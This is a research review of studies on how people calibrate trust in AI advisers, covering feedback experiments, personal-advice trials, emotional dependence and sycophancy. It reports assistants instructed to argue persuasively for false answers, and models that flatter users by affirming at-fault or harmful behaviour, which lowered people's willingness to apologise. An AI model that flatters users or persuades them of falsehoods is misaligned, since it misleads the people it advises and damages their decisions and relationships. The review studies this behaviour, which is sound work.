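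Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Students in a pilot got only 47% of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

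The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. In Experiment 1, the researchers told the assistant, GPT-4.5, to argue for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The student felt very sure of her answers to these four questions, but she was wrong about half of them. The assistant defended her answer twice and opposed it twice. In the fifth conversation, on a question she felt unsure about, it always opposed her answer. She saw the correct answer after every conversation.

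Feedback led the 123 students to rely more on an assistant that was always right and less on one that was often wrong. When the assistant disagreed with them, students with the always-right assistant adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% with the half-right assistant, and from 56% to 35% with the always-wrong one. Track records can't explain the gap in the first conversation, because the assistants didn't have any yet. Students probably found true arguments more convincing than false ones.

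In the fifth conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded students 95% of the time and the half-right one 80%. The assistant that had been wrong all four times before still persuaded them 61% of the time. Part of the rise from 35% comes from the choice of question, since students' confidence averaged 91% on the earlier questions and 21% on this one. Jones and colleagues calculate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, and 61% was reliably above that.

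A good record could lead students to accept a wrong answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued for the wrong answer with about half the students. When it had been right in all four earlier conversations, it persuaded students in 96% of these cases. Across all three groups, students were right on the fifth question 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

The students who used the always-wrong assistant knew that it was often wrong, rating the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7. But they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or someone had told it to mislead them, and rated the two possibilities almost equally (5.7 and 5.9). A shopper who keeps getting bad recommendations may have the same difficulty, and might mistake an attempt to steer her towards certain products for incompetence.

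### What happens without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but did not show them the correct answers, and the differences between the assistants disappeared. Students chose the half-right assistant for the fifth conversation 88% of the time, about as often as the other two, and their reliance showed no trend over the first four conversations.

The two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made it much harder for the assistant to persuade students on the last question, which was now the one the student was most confident about and had answered correctly. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every success in the table below is a case of over-reliance. Half the students had conversations with the assistant, and the other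 half saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

| Form of advice | Correct answers shown? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students in conversations followed an assistant 67% of the time if it had been right earlier and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. For comparison, Jones and colleagues estimated that people this confident would switch by chance about 3% of the time.

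Feedback did not help everyone. Among students whose assistant had always been wrong, 21% gave up a correct answer with feedback, compared with 48% without it. Among those whose assistant had always been right, 67% did so with feedback and 38% without it. After four correct answers, these students had good reason to trust the assistant, but the fifth answer was wrong. A track record shows only how often an adviser is right, so avoiding over-reliance also requires judging whether the current answer is correct.

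The Beta model shows why missing feedback matters. A user can count an error only if she knows it was one. If the new user in the earlier example mistook four wrong answers for right ones, her trust would rise from 80% to 92% instead of falling to 31%. The students in Experiment 2 instead behaved as if the four conversations had taught them nothing about the assistant.

Yet students did notice some difference between right and wrong answers. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation of Experiment 2, they adopted its answer 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. Many evidently resisted a false argument but kept relying on the assistant that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm the error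 before drawing that conclusion.

### Conversations, hints and human advisers

Across all conditions in Experiment 3, assistants persuaded people on the final question 42% of the time in conversation and 17% with a hint. A good track record helped both by a similar proportion. With feedback, it multiplied the odds of success by about eight in conversation and about five with hints, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues infer that people were mostly learning how reliable the assistant's answers were, as they might with any gauge, and that persuasive conversation added a separate boost. They found no robust evidence that five conversations built a special rapport.

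Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online and gave 263 of them an adviser, which was either GPT-5 (a newer OpenAI model from 2025) or a fellow participant. Both kinds of adviser argued for assigned answers and had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Everyone saw the correct answers.

Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser defended the participant's original answer. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed, the results were:

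| Adviser | Right in all earlier conversations | Right in half of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A perfect record helped the AI a lot but barely helped the human advisers. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those talking to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Those talking to a person guessed no better than chance. In labelling experiments, people receive the same advice under two names, but here the two kinds of adviser gave different advice. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. When the assigned answer was true, GPT-5 said something false in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisers. A human adviser could therefore be right every time and still sound uninformed, as when one defended a correct answer by writing that the helium in a balloon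 "makes it defy gravity".

The human advisers were also ordinary participants who often had to defend answers they had not chosen. The 83% and 65% figures are therefore weak evidence of how an AI assistant would compare with a pharmacist or an experienced laptop salesperson.

In Experiment 4, trust also had little room to grow. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation, they sided with it 83% of the time. After four right answers, they did so 90% of the time, but the increase could be due to chance. A comparison that better matched how often the adviser was telling the truth found a rise from 74% to 90%, but that result weakened in a further check. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The invented users above follow a similar pattern, since anyone who starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points but fall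 by as many as 80.

### Whether true answers are easier to argue for

The evidence that people can spot false arguments without feedback is weak, even though an adviser defending a wrong answer has to hide a mistake that a listener might find. On the final question of Experiment 1, assistants won 76% of the time when they argued for the truth and 82% when they argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be chance.

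Jones and colleagues then pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and found a modest advantage for truth. AI advisers won 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The advantage was about one percentage point for people who began 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for those who began 90% confident. Hints without an argument showed no such advantage, so people seem to have needed an argument they could find fault with.

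This protection is limited because participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but students who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder.

Better models may weaken this protection further. In Experiment 4, human advisers won 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the earlier experiments, arguing for the truth had an advantage partly because GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right, almost always when defending a false answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

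### How far the results carry over

The researchers told both models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to say false things. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or any later model gives them. An assistant in ordinary use argues for the answer it has reached and may admit to being unsure, which could make its errors easier to spot than those in the experiments. Its errors could also be harder to spot if it is usually right, because users would have few chances to notice a mistake.

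The participants in Experiments 1 to 3 were psychology students at one American university, aged about 21 on average, who earned nothing for being right. Experiment 4 used a broader group of adults but gave them all feedback. So the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes entirely from students talking to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. All five conversations took place in one session, and in Experiment 1 they lasted 1.2 minutes on average. People who use an assistant for weeks have more chances to notice its mistakes, but also more time to grow attached to it.

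Few real assistants are wrong every time, and scattered errors are harder to learn from than constant ones. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and a user checks one answer in ten, she will catch an error about once in every 200 answers. She might reasonably come to think the assistant is almost perfect, and not know which kinds of questions it gets wrong.

### Which everyday decisions provide feedback

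People can quickly find out whether some advice was right. They see whether a recipe works, whether a suggested fix gets the printer going, and whether a shop is open when the assistant said it would be. People who use an assistant mainly for tasks like these are in a similar position to the students who saw the correct answers.

The results of other advice come late or are hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples of advice with late results. Someone who follows an assistant's pension advice at 30 may not find out how good it was until she is 65, and by then she will hardly remember which assistant gave it. The results of job applications and business decisions are hard to interpret because they depend on many things besides the advice. An applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether the assistant wrote a poor covering letter or the company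 had already chosen someone.

On some questions, people never find out whether the AI's advice was right. Jones and colleagues mention historical, political and interpersonal matters. If an assistant advises someone to end a friendship and she does, she can't know how the friendship would have gone.

With many purchases, consumers can check some of an assistant's advice quickly, some only after years, and some never. A student who buys a laptop on an assistant's advice can time the battery in an afternoon. She will need a few years to learn whether the laptop lasts, and even then one broken hinge may be bad luck. She will probably never know whether the second laptop on the list would have suited her better. She can therefore check the assistant's factual claims much better than its recommendation, and if it is reliable about battery life, she may also come to trust its judgment about what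 she should buy.

Dietvorst and colleagues' own illustration has the same gap. A driver leaves her usual route to avoid traffic, arrives 20 minutes late, and learns from a co-worker that the usual route would have been faster. Without the co-worker, she might have believed that her satnav had spared her a longer delay.

Whether people take advice also affects what they learn about it. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research by Professor de Véricourt and colleagues on people who override a machine's recommendation. These people often never find out whether the machine was right, so they can keep overriding it wrongly without any deep distrust of machines. Someone who ignores a restaurant recommendation, for example, gets no evidence that the restaurant was good. The new user whose trust fell to 31% after four errors would need sixteen right answers for it to recover,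 but she will see them only if she keeps asking.

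## How trust grows over days and weeks of personal advice

Someone who asks an AI assistant about her marriage, her career or her bad back will probably never find out whether the advice was right. In the Beta model, trust changes as a person counts right and wrong answers, and she has none to count, so her trust should stay where it started. Researchers have followed several thousand people for days or weeks after they began taking this kind of advice, and in one trial trust rose anyway.

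### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk with an AI chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The 992 people in the analysis discussed what they value in a relationship, how they show affection, where they need boundaries, how an old hurt had affected them, and how to have a difficult conversation. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, do not name the model behind the chatbot.

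They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first started fresh every day. The second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile of the person, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a questionnaire about their job, personality, values, hobbies and recent life events.

Participants rated the chatbot after each session, and their ratings rose in all three groups. These are the average rises with the version that remembered nothing:

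| Rating | Rise per session | Effect size (d) per session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Competence | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| "I would act on the advice" | 0.08 | 0.08 |

From the first session to the fifth, willingness to act on the advice rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and closeness by about 0.6. The effect sizes look bigger than they would in the meta-analyses of first impressions because Akbulut and colleagues divide by the variation that remains after accounting for each person's usual level, which is smaller than the full spread of answers.

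The cause of the rise is unclear. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the design cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five times. People may give higher ratings as a study becomes familiar. The analysis also leaves out the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out after the first session, and they may have liked the chatbot less. The topics also changed from day to day, and advice about a conversation one has to have is easier to act on than advice about one's ideals.

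A longer trial found much less growth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 American adults. Most of them discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to be agreeable, neutral or challenging. Of the ratings people gave after each session, only their feeling that the AI understood them rose over time, while their views of its helpfulness and their intention to act on its advice did not.

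This result is some evidence against the idea that repeated questions raise ratings by themselves, since these participants answered more than twice as many times. The rise that Akbulut and colleagues found may also not be typical. Feeling understood may have kept growing because users can judge it without a correct answer to check against.

### What an assistant's knowledge of the user changes

Akbulut and colleagues' participants did not feel closer to a personalised chatbot, or find it more competent or useful, even though many developers expect people to trust an assistant more if it knows them. Average closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with a profile. Participants did notice the personalisation. On a seven-point scale of how personalised the chatbot seemed, those whose chatbot had a memory rated it 0.80 points higher than the control group did (d = 0.67),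 and those whose chatbot had a profile rated it 0.94 points higher (d = 0.79).

Personalisation initially made people less willing to act on the advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.34 points lower with memory (d = −0.35) and 0.39 points lower with a profile (d = −0.41). Willingness in the profile group then rose by an extra 0.05 points per session. Akbulut and colleagues describe this as catching up, though at that rate about half the gap would have remained on the fifth day.

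Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know things about them before they had got to know it. This explanation doesn't fit the memory group, because on the first day its chatbot had nothing to remember. But that chatbot had the same instructions to personalise its answers as the profile version, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may account for the difference. The drop may therefore be due more to those particular instructions than to personalisation.

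Memory did lead people to tell the chatbot more. The number of personal details in their messages rose by 0.25 per session in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group. But the memory group did not rate their conversations as any deeper or more intimate, so they may not have realised they were sharing more.

After the last session, participants did a task meant to detect over-reliance. They listed up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip, and were told they would earn 10 cents for each use and another $2 if every use was valid. An "assistant" panel offered 20 suggestions, 10 of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and the profile group 0.17 more, but these differences could easily be chance. The memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the *possible*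 suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17).

The task is a weak test of over-reliance on personal advice. Participants did it only once, at the end, so it cannot show whether five days with a chatbot made them less critical. At least one "impossible" suggestion, using a paperclip to replace a compass needle, works if the paperclip is steel and the user magnetises it. People who know that a paperclip won't slice bread may also still fail to recognise bad advice about a family member.

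### What people do with the advice

People can easily say they would act on advice without doing so. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked participants two to three weeks later whether they had followed the advice they received. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% returned for the follow-up.

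Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. GPT-4o also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

Both figures are self-reported. Participants may misremember, want to please the researchers, or count something they were already planning to do, such as phoning a brother. The control group had the same reasons to say they followed the advice, so the gap of 16 percentage points is better evidence that people take personal advice from AI seriously than the 75.6% figure is. Even the gap is hard to interpret, because advice about a hobby may be easier to ignore, or easier to follow, than advice about a career.

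Some evidence suggests that people weren't answering just to be polite. Those who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so weeks later. They were also more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which they were less likely to have been planning to do anyway.

People followed AI advice even on serious matters. Those with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow it, but 62% of people with the most serious problems also said they had. The rate was also above 60% when the advice itself was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people fail to adjust their reliance to the stakes. That may be so, but people with serious problems also have more reason to act, and if the advice was to see a doctor, perhaps more than 62% should have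 followed it.

Personalisation had a small effect here, in the opposite direction to the one in Akbulut and colleagues' first session. When GPT-4o had access to people's details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The results may differ because these details included people's answers to questions about the problem they wanted to discuss, while Akbulut and colleagues' profiles covered their lives in general. The two trials also measured different things, and a user may find a chatbot presumptuous on the day but later discover that its suggestion suited them.

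Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood and mental health into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies (difference −0.09, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

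Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either kind of conversation compares with having none. It is also hard for a 20-minute conversation to improve someone's well-being, even if the advice is useful. Good advice about a CV, for example, might help someone get a job months later without changing her mood in those two weeks.

### Whether it is reasonable to follow the advice

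Nobody can calculate how often these people over-relied on the advice, because there are no correct answers to compare it with. We can still ask whether the advice was good enough to act on.

The advice was rarely dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model screen GPT-4o's messages and replace any it judged harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand, they found that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. Ordinary users don't have this filter. The low rate of harm also doesn't show that the advice was useful.

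*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with highly rated comments from Reddit users. The study took 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a self-discipline forum with more than two million members. Each request came with four replies: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, fitness training and human resources, and did not know who or what had written each reply.

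Raters scored both models' advice above the top-voted comments for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and fit to the person's situation. They also ranked it higher overall, and the gap grew when they considered which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality. Raters could often tell which replies came from an AI but preferred them anyway.

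So following an assistant's advice on self-discipline seems at least as reasonable as following a popular stranger's. How much more the result shows depends on how well raters can judge advice from a written reply, since nobody tried it out. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that they may not technically qualify.

Length and polish may also have helped the AI. In a second study, with 49 raters and 25 of the requests, the top-voted human comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. Kumar and colleagues also had a language model revise the human comments without human help, which lengthened them to 317 words on average. Raters ranked these revised comments best overall, ahead of revised GPT-4o replies. The model was supposed to preserve each comment's core message, so part of the AI's original advantage may have come from presentation, although the longer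 versions may well contain better advice too.

The ratings don't measure how AI advice would compare with advice from an old friend or a therapist. A friend of ten years knows things about someone that neither a Reddit user nor GPT-4o can learn from one post, and a therapist can ask questions and see what happens the next week.

### Friends, experts and the assistant

The participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial seemed to prefer the AI to both. Before the five days and again afterwards, they rated how comfortable they would be asking various advisers about personal issues. Allowing for their earlier answers, people in the control group ended up less comfortable asking humans than asking the chatbot:

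| Human adviser | Comfort compared with the chatbot (seven-point scale) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| A subject-matter expert, such as a therapist | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| An acquaintance | −1.26 | −1.26 |

The wording of the question gave the chatbot an advantage. At first the question was about "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, but afterwards it was about the chatbot that the participant had just used for five days. The friend was described as "a friend" both times. People might feel more comfortable with a particular adviser they know than with a general category. Comfort also differs from trust in the sense used here. Someone may find it easier to confess something to a chatbot because nobody they know will hear about it, but still believe that their therapist gives better advice.

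Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking humans for advice, while the profile group's comfort with friends and experts stayed about the same. The differences in the table don't show whether comfort with people fell, because they would be the same if it had stayed level and comfort with the chatbot had risen. The profile group's advantage over the control group was clear for experts (0.30 points), but for friends (0.25 points) it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a stored profile seems more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's conversation, and so less like a replacement for a person, but they did not test this directly.

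Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people about a problem of their own. Participants valued emotional support far more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but they valued practical information about equally from both (d = −0.04). This suggests that an AI can replace a friend's practical advice more easily than the friend's sympathy.

An agreeable assistant can also narrow the gap between how well people feel understood by AI and by other people. In the three-week trial, users of the neutral version of GPT-4o rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI on understanding them, compared with 0.13 points among users of the agreeable version. The agreeable version also narrowed the gap between the AI and friends and family as sources of personal advice by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

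People who used the agreeable AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Because both groups used an AI, this difference is evidence about the effect of an agreeable manner and does not show that taking advice from an assistant makes human company less satisfying in general. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that indiscriminate agreement could do harm.

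People didn't spend less time with others, at least within three weeks (d = −0.03). But AI might first displace conversations about problems, so that someone sees her friends as often as before but stops asking them what to do. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with the agreeable or the neutral GPT-4o and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the agreeable version felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18).

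### Heavy use and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longest trials. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether participants typed or talked to it, and whether participants discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

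People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and saw less of other people at the end of the trial, after adjusting for their starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, which the researchers measured by asking about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it. This measure is narrower than this report's definition of dependence because it leaves out whether a person's own judgment or other sources of advice have weakened. Most people had little emotional dependence, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

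Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, by about 0.13 points for each additional point of trust. But Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or the reverse. The link with time spent has the same weakness, because participants chose how long to talk and may have talked longer because they were lonely. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

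The researchers did assign conversation topics at random, and people assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could discuss anything. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. Someone who never confides in an assistant could therefore still come to depend on it, perhaps by asking it about other things.

Trials with volunteers may miss the rare users who are badly affected. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Another Claude model classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

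Severe dependence was rare. The classifier's most serious level of "reliance and dependency" describes a user who cannot function without the AI, and The Decoder reports that about one conversation in 2,500 was at this level. Some of these users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, this rate would mean 40,000 such conversations daily. Fewer people would be involved, because someone in this state probably starts many conversations.

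A milder problem was more common, especially in personal advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They rated this risk as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one common pattern, users asked what to text a partner or a date, sent Claude's wording with little or no change, and came back for the next message. In about 50 cases, users wrote that they regretted sending such messages, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

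These are signs of risk in single conversations, and most users never report how things turned out. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users over time, so their data do not show how many people who ask AI to write one text message end up unable to write their own. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have come to trust AI more, but the kind of user who sends ratings may also have changed. Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general.

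## How an assistant's manner raises trust without raising accuracy

People who can't check an assistant's answer may have little except how it is written to help them decide how far to trust it. The answer may agree with them, sound certain, be long, read smoothly or be kind. Researchers have varied most of these cues while keeping the quality of the advice the same, to see whether trust changes.

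### Confident wording and longer explanations

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability, and these probabilities are a fair guide to whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the explanation, which can sound certain whether the answer is right or wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose as a result.

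Researchers showed 122 American adults answers from three models, with the explanations the models normally give, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Using the model's own probabilities | Using people's estimates |
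|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 (2023) | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 78% | 59% |

People also overestimated how accurate the answers were, partly because of the study's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to better answers would have overestimated the models' accuracy even after reading every explanation carefully. The design does less to explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

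In a second experiment with 179 people, the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The answer stayed the same, so neither the stated confidence nor the length of the explanation could make it more accurate.

People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the model sounded surer or gave a longer explanation. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure used in the table was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

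Confident wording can be useful if it matches the probability the model gives its answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two matched, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. People then estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A shopper who reads "I'm not sure" can look the answer up, but the experiment did not test this.

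These models are old, and newer ones answer far more of such questions correctly, so high trust would now be justified more often. But the finding about length concerns how people read, which a better model does not obviously change.

The effect of fluency alone is less clear, because assistants write smoothly whether they are right or wrong. When Kumar and colleagues had a language model polish Reddit users' advice, raters liked the polished versions more, but these were also much longer.

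### An assistant that takes the user's side

Agreement has a larger effect than any of these cues, at least when people ask about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models affirm what users have done or plan to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral.

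The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. People on the forum describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of affirmation was 0%. The models affirmed these posters 51% of the time on average, and they affirmed the harmful acts 47% of the time.

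Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this figure covers the general requests and the Reddit posts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points. Humans affirmed the user in 39% of the general requests, and a chart in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts the 11 models 38 to 55 points higher. The average model would then be at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give only 58%. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase cannot be calculated because the human rate is zero.

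The rates count only replies that clearly took a side. On the general requests, the median model did so in 885 of 3,027 replies, so the 87% does not describe all of an assistant's replies. The models also differed widely. On the Reddit posts, Gemini affirmed the author 18% of the time and Qwen 79%.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own over eight turns with either an agreeable or a critical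 chatbot. The agreeable one affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after an agreeable reply than after a critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
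| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences are larger than chance would explain. In the live chat, the most realistic of the three, the 95% interval for the difference in feeling in the right is 0.81 to 1.26, and for willingness to repair it is −0.75 to −0.22. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

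In the imagined conflicts, the agreeable reply contradicted what almost any outsider would have said, yet people trusted its writer's ability about half a point more. This is the clearest case here of trust rising as the advice gets worse. In the live chat, nobody knows who was at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been justified.

Participants trusted a reply less if they believed that an AI had written it, but a reply that agreed with them affected their judgment just as much whether they attributed it to an AI or a person. Stanford reports that people rated the agreeable chatbot as objective as the less agreeable one, perhaps because its replies seldom said outright that the user was right. For example, when one user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from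 a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

### Objections to the comparison

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng argues that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people respond in real social life, where they flatter each other too. A friend who hears about the same quarrel may well take the user's side.

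In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online judges. They accept that close friends might respond differently. The objection concerns how much more sycophantic models are than people, so it does not affect the three experiments, which compare one AI reply with another.

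A weakness of the experiments is that they had no group without advice and no group that received neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Without either comparison, the results show only the difference between supportive and critical replies, and some of that difference may come from the criticism. Critical replies could have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice, and could also have lowered their trust in the chatbot.

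In March 2026, for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults each make ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how large a tax bill would be. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without advice or after talking for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In half of the chats, the model had instructions meant to imitate an ordinary assistant. In the other half, it was also instructed to make the person feel confident in their leaning.

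The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the assistant to push people further apart. It also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer (by 0.12 standard deviations). With the extra-agreeable version, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

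An assistant that leans towards the user's view can therefore still leave her better informed than she would have been alone, because some of what it tells her is new. Making the assistant more agreeable removes that benefit. People also rated the more agreeable version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points), and were no more eager to use it again.

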